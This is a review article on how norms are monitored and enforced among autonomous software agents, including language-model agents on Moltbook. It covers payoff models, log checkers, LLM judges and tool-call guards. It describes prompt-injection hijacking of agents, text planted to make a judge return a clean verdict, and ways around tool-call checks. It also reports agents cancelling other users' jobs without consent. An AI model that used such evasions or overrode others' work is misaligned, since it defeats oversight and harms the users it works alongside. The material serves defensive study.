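# Monitoring autonomous software agents to enforce norms and protect well-behaved agents

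## Software agents, norms and why open networks need monitoring

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal on behalf of a person, a firm or another program. Examples include a web crawler that decides which pages to fetch and a language-model program that posts product announcements for its owner. When agents with different owners share a network, some break the common rules, often at the expense of those that follow them. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how multiple agents interact, have worked since the 1990s on how to detect and respond to such behaviour. The problem has become more practical now that people run large numbers of language-model agents on shared platforms.

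*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* by Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) uses a forum as its running example. Agents belonging to different owners post content to the web, and the forum forbids some of it, such as copyrighted images and abusive comments. The forum is an open system, a network that agents with different owners and designs can join and leave. Each prohibition is a norm, which is a breakable rule about what agents must, may or must not do. A compliant (or well-behaved) agent keeps the norms, and a violator breaks one. A monitor observes the agents and judges whether any of them broke a norm; it may be a component of the forum or another agent. A sanction is a penalty for a violation, such as a fine, a lower reputation or exclusion.

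Norm violations need not be deliberate. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, trained language models on bad advice and insecure code, then placed them in simulated markets and communities unrelated to that training. Despite instructions to follow the local norms, these models broke them far more often than models trained on good advice and secure code.

Moltbook is a discussion forum for software agents. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts made there by about 120,000 authors between 27 January and 9 March 2026. They traced 106,916 owners through linked X accounts, and all but eight of these ran a single agent. The owners may not all be separate people, however, because 71% of the X accounts had no picture and no description, which is also what one party with many throwaway accounts would produce.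 People can also post through agent accounts, so some of the apparent agents are people.

### The benevolent agent assumption

Early research could largely do without monitors because the agents it studied had no reason to cheat, though they could fail or get in each other's way. In the early 1980s the field, then called distributed artificial intelligence, studied groups of agents that divided a task among themselves to finish sooner or to do more than one agent could. A team that designs every agent can program them all to cooperate. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) wrote that virtually everyone in the field assumed agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, and so would share data and carry out whatever tasks other agents requested. They called this the "benevolent agent assumption".

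Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that agents in the real world would have goals of their own. One of their examples is an automated secretary that arranges a schedule with somebody else's secretary while representing its own owner's wishes. Both sides want a meeting but differ over when. Rosenschein and Genesereth stressed that conflict between agents is seldom total. This makes norms worth having, because two agents can both gain from a rule while each would gain still more by breaking it.

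Forty years later, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested fairly directly what changes when agents have different owners. The same requests went either to one agent serving every user or to a team with a separate agent for each user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent reached 64% of the best achievable value. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

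Much of this loss seems to come from poor coordination rather than rule-breaking. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. But some agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs without it. A norm against touching other people's jobs might therefore protect individual users but lower the group's total, and a high group score does not show that the compliant agents did well.

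### Why a compliant agent can lose

In the forum of Alechina and colleagues, a permitted post is worth 1 to the agent that makes it, and a deliberate forbidden post is worth more than 1, since otherwise no agent would have a reason to risk it. Forbidden posts harm the forum, which may face fines or lawsuits. Suppose they also harm the other agents, because readers abandon a forum full of spam. Let there be two agents, where a forbidden post is worth 1.5 to its author and reduces the other's payoff by 1. The payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's listed first.

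| | Second agent complies | Second agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| First agent complies | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| First agent violates | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Whatever the second agent does, the first gains 0.5 by violating the norm. The second faces the same choice, so both violate and end with 0.5 each, half of what they would get if both complied. If one agent complies anyway, it gets 0 and the violator gets 1.5.

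The numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears even when each violation does very little harm. Suppose there are *n* agents and each forbidden post reduces every other agent's payoff by *c*. The agents do better if they all comply than if they all violate the norm whenever (*n* − 1)*c* is greater than 0.5. On a forum of 1,001 agents, *c* only has to be slightly more than 0.0005. No single agent would notice a loss that small or make an effort to stop it.

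This table is the prisoner's dilemma, and Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed a solution. Each agent announces the set of joint outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fair arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap and both agents carry out their part. A rational agent will include mutual compliance and the outcome in which it alone violates, but never the outcome in which it alone complies. The two sets overlap only in mutual compliance, so both agents comply.

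The argument works because agents in the model must keep their deals. On an open network, nobody can force another owner's program to do so, and something has to replace that compulsion. An agent can accept the forum's rules when it registers and break them with its first post.

Language models do not calculate payoffs as the agents in these theoretical models do, and Ye and Steinhardt warn that guarantees that assume perfect rationality fail for them. But incentives can still lead language models to behave harmfully. Ye and Steinhardt cite earlier experiments in which social media agents that optimised for engagement learned to post misleading content, and pricing agents that competed for profit settled on prices that harmed consumers.

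### Regimentation and enforcement

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, ask how a designer can get agents to comply with a system's norms. One basic choice is between regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by checking each action before it takes effect. Enforcement detects violations and responds with sanctions. For example, a forum that limits agents to three posts a day can regiment the limit by refusing a fourth post, or enforce it by letting the post appear and then suspending the agent. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* that the enforcer can be a central authority, the other agents or the agent itself. They also use "sanction" more broadly than is usual here, to include rewards for compliance.

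Regimentation prevents harm before it happens, but *Governing Governance* (2017) gives two reasons for caution. The hard constraint has to be feasible to build, and it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. A program can easily count posts, but it is harder for it to judge whether a comment is defamatory or a quoted price is out of date. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) likewise describes the regimentation of all actions as often difficult or impossible. A filter can also block a permitted post by mistake, which harms the agent it should protect.

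Enforcement can take circumstances into account. Yan and colleagues designed a programming language for norms in which a fine can apply only if the agent was not in an emergency. A second norm obliges another agent to impose the fine, and removes that agent from the system if it fails to do so. But enforcement begins after the harm has happened, and the violator must still be found and sanctioned. Alechina and colleagues point out that an agent can leave an open system and return under another identity, so fines may be impossible to collect. Their own scheme pays monitors in tokens and does not depend on fines. It combines elements of prevention and enforcement. A monitor examines a post before it appears and discards it if it is forbidden, but in the version with deliberate violators, some posts appear unchecked.

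Moltbook offers some evidence on how hard constraints and soft guidance compare. Its agents regularly fetch instruction files from the site, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to those files. One change limited new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours, and average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until the site made it a step in the checklist that agents execute. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not.

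That is probably broadly right, but some of the "hard" constraints look soft. The ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community was a sentence in an instruction file, which an agent could ignore. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% at first, but after a later change to the site's rules they made up 53% of the community's content. New agents also still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the supposed limit of 3, which suggests the site did not block every post over the limit.

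### How compliant agents come to harm

Other parties can exploit a compliant agent, outcompete it, impersonate it, hijack it or falsely accuse it.

A violator exploits compliant agents when it benefits from their restraint. Ye and Steinhardt simulated a fishery in which agents share a lake whose fish stock regrows, and agents that limit their catch leave more fish for those that don't. On the forum, useful posts attract readers, and a spammer takes advantage of that audience.

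One agent can outcompete another even if they share no common stock, as long as it gains something at the other's expense. For example, if advertisers compete for readers' votes, an agent that wins votes with an invented product claim takes them from honest advertisers. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten accounts produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items, and that these accounts collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Voters clearly did not punish these accounts. It is less clear whether a harmful post earned more votes than a harmless one, because several of the accounts posted in enormous volume.

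Impersonation lets an attacker exploit an agent's good reputation at the agent's expense. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company that found the flaw, describes a database that exposed the login keys of every registered agent. With a key, an attacker could post and send messages as that agent. One exposed record belonged to an agent with a score of 502,223 on Moltbook's reputation system, so its key would have given an attacker use of a valuable reputation. Fortune (2026) reported about 1.5 million exposed credentials.

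A hijacker gets control of the agent itself, usually by feeding it text that it treats as instructions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were manipulative rhetoric, which the firm admits its classifier may overcount. The more relevant figure for hijacking is the 3,378 posts (1.48%) with explicitly malicious content, including attempts to harvest credentials and to get agents to run commands or install untrusted add-ons. This figure includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which summarises several studies of Moltbook, adds that agents push back on risky instructions inconsistently.

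False accusations can come from a monitor's honest mistake or from violators, who sometimes report compliant competitors to have them removed. Impersonation and hijacking can also get a compliant agent blamed, because the forbidden post appears under the victim's name. Sanctions that would otherwise help an exploited agent then punish the wrong party.

### Two measures of protection

One way to measure whether a mechanism protects compliant agents is to compare their payoff with that of violators. Suppose a mechanism imposes a sanction of size *f*, correctly punishes a share *t* of violators (its true positive rate) and wrongly punishes a share *q* of compliant agents (its false positive rate). On average, the sanction reduces a violator's payoff by *tf* and a compliant agent's by *qf*, so the compliant agent's relative payoff rises by (*t* − *q*)*f*. If the mechanism punishes both groups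 at the same rate, compliant agents gain no relative advantage, however large the sanction is.

Protecting compliant agents requires a higher value of (*t* − *q*)*f* than deterring violations does. In the payoff table, an agent gains 0.5 by violating, so an agent that weighs its payoffs will comply once (*t* − *q*)*f* exceeds 0.5. Some agents violate whatever the payoff, because of faulty training or because they have been hijacked. A compliant agent that meets one of these receives 1.5 less than the violator, and the gap closes only when (*t* − *q*)*f* reaches 1.5. If *t* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1 and *f* = 1, then (*t* − *q*)*f* is 0.7, which is enough to deter an agent that weighs its payoffs. Against a violator that ignores them, the compliant agent still ends with −0.1 and the violator with 0.7.

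The false positive rate also needs to be tracked separately, because an average does not show what happens to wrongly punished agents. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, an agent that the mechanism removes earns nothing for the rest of the run. Measuring the rate requires knowing which agents really broke a norm, which is hard outside a simulation. On Moltbook, 10a Labs labelled 1.48% of posts malicious, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 7.2% using similar categories but a different classifier and a longer sample that included comments.

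For given detection and error rates, the share of punishments that fall on compliant agents depends on how common violators are. In a forum with 100,000 compliant agents and 1,000 violators, a mechanism that catches 90% of violators and wrongly punishes 2% of compliant agents would punish 900 violators and 2,000 compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt tested populations that were half compliant and half not, where the same rates would mean 45 punished violators for every compliant agent punished by mistake.

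## What a monitor can observe and how it recognises a violation

A mechanism's ability to catch violators without punishing compliant agents by mistake depends first on what its monitor can observe. A monitor seldom observes agents directly. It usually checks a log, a stored list of events in the order they happened, against the norms.

### From an act to a record

The fullest log of an agent built on a language model is what Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, call a trajectory. It contains the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools with their arguments, and the results those tools return. If an agent emails an invoice, the trajectory holds the user's request, the call to the email program with the recipient and text, and the program's confirmation. On an open network, the agent's owner normally has this log, but the platform does not. A forum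 can log only what reaches its own servers, such as a post, the account that sent it and the time, so it has no record of where the agent got the text.

Somebody also has to report the events, and may gain by reporting them falsely. Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, discuss a supplier that tells a buyer the goods are in stock, after which the buyer has seven days to pay or cancel. If the supplier's word is the only evidence of payment, the supplier can take the money, say nothing and get an honest buyer punished. If a message from the buyer announcing payment is enough, a buyer that never pays can send the message and escape punishment. Modgil and colleagues therefore want both sides to agree in advance on which event counts as payment and on an observer they both trust to report it. For example, the bank could report when the money arrives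 in the supplier's account.

The monitor then needs a rule that translates the raw event into the terms of the norm. In *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) describe INSTAL, a framework in which the designer writes such rules explicitly. Under such a rule, a bank transfer with the reference "order 17" could count as payment for order 17.

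### Writing a norm that a program can test

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) represents a norm in four parts: a condition that brings it into force, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. An agent violates an obligation if it has not done what the norm requires by the deadline. It violates a prohibition if it does the forbidden thing before the prohibition lapses at the deadline.

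The payment norm fits this form. The condition is that the supplier reports an order in stock, the obligation is to pay for the order or cancel it, the deadline is the end of the seventh day after the report, and the sanction might be a fine. To check the norm, a program reads the log from the beginning and keeps a yes-or-no flag for whether the obligation is in force. At each entry it does the following:

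1. If the condition holds, it turns the flag on.
2. If the flag is on and the deadline has arrived without payment or cancellation, it reports a violation.
3. If the flag is on and the buyer has paid or cancelled, it turns the flag off.

Here is a log with two orders, each of which needs its own flag.

| Day | Logged event | Order 17 | Order 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier reports order 17 in stock | in force | not in force |
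| 3 | Supplier reports order 18 in stock | in force | in force |
| 6 | Bank reports payment for order 17 | fulfilled | in force |
| 8 | Clock reaches the deadline for order 17 | fulfilled | in force |
| 10 | Clock reaches the deadline for order 18 | fulfilled | violated |
| 11 | Bank reports payment for order 18 | fulfilled | violated |

The log must include the clock entries because a buyer's failure to pay produces no event. The payment on day 11 comes too late to change the verdict.

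Suppose the bank's report on day 6 goes missing. The program finds a violation on day 8 and fines a buyer that paid on time. Gaps in a log tend to hurt compliant agents in this way when the norm is an obligation. When it is a prohibition, they tend to help violators, because a forbidden post that nobody logged goes unpunished. Criado and Such's *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* addresses the risk to compliant agents by adding a verdict of "unknown". Their monitor declares an obligation violated only if it has a record of what every agent did at that step. With the bank's report missing, it would fine neither the buyer that paid on time nor one that never paid.

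Without a deadline, a monitor may never be able to establish that an obligation has been violated. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. No finite log can show a violation of that rule, because the payment might still arrive later. The paper's monitor therefore has three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated, and not yet either.

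Alamdari and colleagues write norms in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". After each event, the monitor rewrites the norm as whatever still has to happen. For order 18, the remaining norm after day 3 is "pay or cancel by day 10". Once that becomes impossible, the formula reduces to "false" and the monitor reports a violation. It also keeps the events that changed the formula, which an agent's owner could use to contest a wrong verdict. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are correct as long as the events are labelled correctly, which is a much safer assumption for bank payments than for abusive comments.

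### Actions the monitor does not see

A complete log is often too expensive or impossible to get. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study which monitors to deploy on a limited budget when each covers only part of the system. Criado and Such take the monitors as fixed and infer unrecorded actions from the recorded ones.

In one example, three robots move between six offices, labelled a to f. A norm forbids a robot from entering an office that another robot occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices a, d and e, and the monitor has recorded these positions. All three then move at the same time. A camera records robot 1 going from a to b, but no camera covers the other two moves.

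At the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 must have got there from e, where it started, and robot 1 was still in a when that move began, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an "identified" violation because the monitor can tell which forbidden action took place. Robot 2 started in d, where the only corridors lead to a and e. Both had a robot in them, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went. This is a "discovered" violation because the monitor can tell that the robot broke the norm but not which forbidden move it made.

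The two robots don't seem equally at fault. Robot 3 could have gone to f, which was empty, but Robot 2 had no permitted move, because every robot in the example has to move at every step. Criado and Such say that they want to monitor norms, not settle who is responsible, and that cases like this can reveal a badly designed norm. But a system that automatically fined every discovered violation would sometimes fine agents that had no way to comply.

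Criado and Such tested the method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots that moved at random. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only the recorded moves detected 31% of violations. With inference, it identified 40% and discovered another 12%. With cameras in 80% of the corridors, inference raised detection from 78% to 95%. These figures come from a fast version of the method that considers each unseen robot separately. A search through every combination of moves did about as well in small buildings and 18% better on average in more complicated random worlds, but it takes too long with many agents.

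The method reconstructs an action only if no other action fits the record, so it should not produce false accusations as long as its model of the world is correct. That model has to list every possible action and its effects, and nothing except those actions may change the world. These conditions are much more realistic for robots in corridors than for language-model agents on a forum. For example, an agent that quotes a private message has probably read the message, but it could also have got the quotation from another agent.

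### Replacing a norm that the monitor cannot check

Alechina, Dastani and Logan instead change the norm. In their main example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera can detect whether a car is going faster than 70, but it cannot distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70, so it cannot check the limit.

Their procedure first groups the situations that the monitor cannot tell apart. It then prohibits a group only if every situation in it breaks the original norm. Here the groups are {60, 70} and {80}. The first contains a legal speed, 60, so the procedure drops it, and the new norm forbids only speeds above 70. Anyone who breaks the new norm has also broken the old one, so no compliant driver gets a fine. Drivers at 70 also avoid a fine, although they break the original norm.

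For an obligation, the procedure instead widens what counts as fulfilment. A university might require lecturers to send students proper feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and some minimum amount of text for each part of the work, so a lecturer who sends filler will pass. Alechina, Dastani and Logan prove that no other norm the monitor can check without punishing compliant agents misses fewer violations than their replacement.

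The earlier measure of protection, (*t* − *q*)*f*, shows why a monitor can protect compliant agents better by missing some violations. Suppose 40% of speeding drivers drive at 80 and the rest at 70. Fining only those above 70 catches 40% of speeding drivers and no compliant ones (*t* = 0.4, *q* = 0), so compliant drivers gain 0.4*f* relative to speeding ones. Fining everyone who might be speeding catches all speeding drivers but also fines all compliant ones (*t* = 1, *q* = 1), so compliant drivers gain nothing.

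But the 0.4 may not last, because Alechina, Dastani and Logan want agents to know which norm is really in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. A driver who knows this can do 70 with no risk of a penalty, and if every speeding driver slows to 70, *t* falls to 0. Compliant drivers are still never punished under the weaker norm, but drivers who take advantage of them are no longer punished either. Weakening the norm is also not always an option. Criado and Such point out that online marketplaces such as eBay cannot rewrite trading law to match what they can observe.

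### Language models as judges

A program can easily check norms about payments or speeds. A ban on deceptive product claims is harder to check because no list of words separates false claims from true ones. Operators increasingly give norms like this to a language model in ordinary language, together with a post or a log, and ask whether the norm was violated.

The accuracy of such judges varies widely with the task. For *AutoRAS* (2026), people labelled 100 runs of agent systems on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, marking each of nine types of failure as present or absent. Four language models agreed with between 94.9% and 96.6% of these 900 labels. However, the labels described failures at a task, not violations of a norm. Agreement may also overstate how well the models detect failures, because a judge that always answered "absent" would score well if most types of failure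 were absent from most runs.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports much worse results. A language-model judge examined 72 agent runs, 38 with a violation and 34 safe. It detected 52.6% of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. A version with three steps of context detected 57.9% but wrongly flagged 47.1%, so *t* − *q* fell from 0.14 to 0.11. With so few runs, that drop could easily be due to chance. Sanctions based on either version's verdicts would do little for compliant agents.

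A judge may lack the facts it needs to tell whether an action breaks a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study actions that look proper but break an organisation's rules because of facts the agent cannot see. For instance, an agent might send a customer a file as its user asked, when a restriction stored in another database forbids it. A checker with access to the missing facts reached 93.0% accuracy on Wu and Gong's test, which suggests that better information can matter at least as much as a better judge.

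When people reviewed all 600 runs in Wu and Gong's test, they changed 5.3% of the original labels used as the answer key. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a language model determined the "true" violations. A more expensive model agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents, and a cheaper one flagged too little. A difference of a few points in accuracy may therefore mean very little.

Alamdari and colleagues found that language models acting as judges also become less accurate as the relevant events get further apart and as the number of rules or facts to track grows. They propose using a language model to label each event, for example as "invoice received" or "invoice paid", and temporal logic to check the labels against the rules. In simulated delivery, cooking and science tasks, small models used in this way matched or beat much stronger models that judged the whole log alone. The comparison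 may slightly favour the combined method, because the correct answers came from the same logic applied to perfect labels. Where the logical and English versions of a rule differed, a judge that correctly followed the English would be marked wrong.

Nagarajan and colleagues shorten the record instead. One model reads the log once, without seeing any norm, and writes a "ledger", a factual account of each action with its recipients, amounts and results. A second model then judges each norm from the ledger alone. They tested this on 300 runs with norms that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user has not mentioned. They measured AUC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen violating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.777 when it read the ledger and 0.706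 when it read the full log. A larger model that read the full log scored 0.713.

The ledger also reduces the computation needed to check old behaviour against new norms. Checking eight norms took about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as rereading the log each time, including the tokens used to write the ledger. An operator that used this to impose sanctions would need to avoid punishing agents for conduct that the rules allowed at the time. Ledgers worked badly for norms about the content of messages, because the summary can leave out the words that determine whether a message breaks the norm. This is a serious weakness on a forum, where many norms are about message content.

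A violator can also put text in a post or message telling the judge to return a clean verdict. Nagarajan and colleagues tell their judge to ignore any instructions in the record, but a language model may not always obey. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour by the most capable models are weakening.

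### False alarms when violations are rare

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when violations are rare, as with the punished agents in the earlier forum example. Suppose agents on a network take 100,000 actions, of which 2% are violations. A monitor that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions raises 1,900 correct alarms and 1,960 false ones.

Successful enforcement increases the share of alarms that are false. If sanctions cut violations to 1% of actions, the same monitor raises 950 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct. The first judge in *SafetyDrift* is much less accurate. At its rates, 100,000 runs with violations in 2% of them would produce about 1,050 correct alarms and 37,400 false ones.

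The more actions an agent takes, the more likely the monitor is to flag it wrongly at least once. With a false positive rate of 2% per action and independent errors, a compliant agent that takes 50 actions has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A forum that suspended agents after a single alarm would eventually suspend most of its active, well-behaved members.

A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates reviews all 3,860 alarms from the first example, and the operator acts only when both monitors agree. If their errors are independent, 1,805 correct alarms remain and only about 39 false ones. The operator misses another 95 real violations but spares nearly all the compliant agents that the first monitor wrongly flagged. However, two language models may well make the same mistakes. If both classify a sarcastic comment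 as abuse, the second check doesn't protect the agent that posted it.

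## Blocking forbidden actions before they happen

Regimentation checks each action before it takes effect. This requires a component between the agent and the network that can pass the action on or refuse it. A refused post doesn't harm anyone or benefit its author.

Blocking can protect compliant agents better than sanctions do, as the earlier payoff table shows. In that table, a forbidden post earns its author 1.5 instead of 1 and reduces the other agent's payoff by 1. Suppose one agent always complies, the other always violates, and the component blocks a share *t* of forbidden posts and a share *q* of permitted ones. On average, the compliant agent receives (1 − *q*) − (1 − *t*), or *t* − *q*, and the violator receives 1.5(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, they receive 0.7 and 0.3. With a sanction of 1 at the same rates, they received −0.1 and 0.7.

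### Governors in an electronic market

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, presented a platform for "electronic institutions", in which software mediates everything that agents say to one another. Their example is a market where buyers and sellers trade by auction. A protocol lists the messages that agents in each role may send at each stage of the auction. A bid travels as follows:

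1. The buyer sends the bid to its governor, a program that the platform assigns to it. The buyer has no other connection to the market.
2. The governor forwards the bid to the scene manager, the program that runs this auction.
3. The scene manager checks whether the protocol allows such a message at this stage and whether the bid meets any further conditions.
4. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates its record of the auction and sends the bid to the governors of the agents it is addressed to, which deliver it. If not, the bid goes no further and the buyer's governor reports the failure.

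In one run, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid 18 euros for zero units, and the scene manager rejected the bid.

The scene manager keeps a record of the participants, their roles, the current stage of the auction and the contents of earlier messages. Each governor shares this record and keeps a list of its own agent's outstanding obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, for example, its governor adds an obligation to pay and removes it once the buyer has paid.

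In their survey of computational models, Alechina and colleagues write that agents can never violate the norms in ISLANDER, the tool designers use to specify AMELI's rules. This claim is more plausible for prohibitions than for obligations, because a governor can withhold a forbidden bid. If a buyer doesn't pay, however, the governor that Esteva and colleagues describe only records the debt and informs the buyer.

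### The same law at every agent

Every message in an AMELI auction goes through one scene manager. *Law-Governed Interaction*, by Minsky and Ungureanu, removes that bottleneck by giving each agent its own controller. All the controllers apply the same rules, called the law. In an example where many clients use one database, the law gives each client a budget of queries to stop some from crowding out the rest. The client's controller stores the budget, and the client cannot alter it.

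When a client sends a query, its controller checks the budget. If the budget is above zero, the controller subtracts one and forwards the query. Otherwise, it blocks the query. The controller also attaches a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law, to each query it forwards. The controller at the database delivers the query only if the hash matches that of its own law.

Each decision depends only on the message and on what the local controller has stored, so no central server is needed. This holds even when clients trade query budget. If one client gives another five queries, the sender's controller subtracts five and the recipient's adds five, so the total stays the same without any program tracking it. A central "secretary" admits new members and supplies the law, but later messages do not pass through it.

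A controller can also carry out some obligations itself. Under one version of the law, a client that makes no query for ten seconds must give up its budget, and its controller sends the budget back. The controller can do this because it holds the budget, but it could not make a seller ship goods.

The design also protects compliant agents from congestion, because an agent that sends too many messages floods its own controller and delays mainly itself. With a central coordinator, the same flood would delay everyone.

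Minsky and Ungureanu estimated that controllers on the agents' own machines would add about 2% to the time a message takes between distant networks, while a central coordinator would add about 100%. But owners can tamper with controllers on their own machines. To guard against deliberate violators, Minsky and Ungureanu recommend certified controllers on machines that a trusted authority maintains, which would add about 200%. An open network would therefore lose the speed advantage over a central coordinator, but it would still avoid a single point of congestion.

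### Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

Agents built on language models act mainly through tool calls, such as a call to an email or payment program. A program that intercepts these calls does much the same job as a governor. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing the rules. This one applies to a robot that does household tasks:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
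trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The rule applies whenever the robot is about to pour something. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds if the target is missing from a list of things that may get wet. Houseplants are on the list, so the robot can water them, but laptops are not, so the program stops the robot before it pours anything on one. Other rules can require the user's approval, substitute a different action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

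*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that checks messages between agents as well as tool calls. It reduces each one to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. It then looks for a rule that permits the action and refuses if there is none. A permission can come with a duty. For instance, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of security. The prototype can block the installation, but it cannot force the agent to send the notice, so it sets a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

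In both systems, the rules run outside the language model, so a hijacked agent can attempt a forbidden call, but the rule will block it whatever the agent says. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this kind of separation in a simulated settlement. They gave its inhabitants false information, which led to 5,455 attempts at invalid actions, and the settlement's rules blocked every one. However, the experiment did not include a capable agent trying to get around the rules.

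### Block rates, false blocks and delay

Wang and colleagues' rules reduced hazardous outcomes in household tasks to zero in all ten categories tested, from as high as 79%. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. In tests with agents that write code, the rules stopped 333 programs for review, and reviewers allowed 58 (17%) to run because those programs were harmless. People wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the rules would probably do worse against hazards nobody had described.

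*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On a benchmark of agents that handle customer requests, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls. None of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped took effect. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when the guard gave feedback with each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when the guard refused without feedback. Feedback is therefore a simple way to reduce the harm to agents that make an honest mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking can raise task success, because it stops an agent from corrupting data in a way that would make the task impossible.

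Results are worse when an adversary tries to manipulate the agent. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two guards, Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard, against adversaries who adapt their approach during a conversation. Policy-Guard reads the whole conversation and the policy before it evaluates a call. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a separate test of generic monitoring rules on recorded runs.

| Check | What was counted | Stopped or flagged under attack | Stopped or flagged in ordinary use |
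|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Guard | calls that change data | 5.0–25.0% | 0.0–5.9% |
| Policy-Guard | calls that change data | 20.7–57.5% | 18.4–38.3% |
| Generic rules | attacks and ordinary runs | 70.1–71.8% | 29.3% |

The ranges cover different assistants. Some blocks in ordinary use were correct, because agents sometimes break a policy even when no one is attacking them. But the guard that stopped more calls under attack also stopped far more in ordinary use. If a forum's filter blocked 70% of forbidden posts and 29% of permitted ones, the compliant agent in the earlier example would receive 0.41 and the violator 0.45, so the violator would still do slightly better.

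A designer must also decide what happens when the check breaks down. In *TACT-Bench*, a call goes through if the guard hits an error, which helps violators. Joshi and colleagues' prototype refuses the call, which also stops compliant agents from working.

Fixed rules add little delay. Wang and colleagues' program takes 1 to 3 milliseconds to test a rule's conditions, and Joshi and colleagues' prototype takes under 10 milliseconds per decision, although they report no block rates. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into conditions that a program can test. Each check takes 0.27 seconds, and the total, including the translation, averages 4.38 seconds per run. Having a language model judge the actions themselves is slower. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this for critical operations, which raised the average time for a software task from 60 seconds to 108.

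### Ways around the check

A check can block only the actions that pass through it. Law-governed interaction regulates the messages agents send, not what they do internally, and a forum cannot block a message that two agents exchange outside it.

Tool calls have a similar gap. An agent forbidden to use the "delete file" tool may still be able to write and run a program that deletes the file. *LEANGUARD* stops calls whose effects it cannot determine, such as operating system commands, but this also blocks harmless commands. *ActPlane* (2026) instead puts the check inside the operating system, where it applies to whatever the agent's programs do. With 100 rules in force, it slowed the test workloads by less than 8.4%. This approach suits a company that runs its own agents. On an open network, each owner controls the operating system its agent runs on, so the platform cannot be sure the check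 is there.

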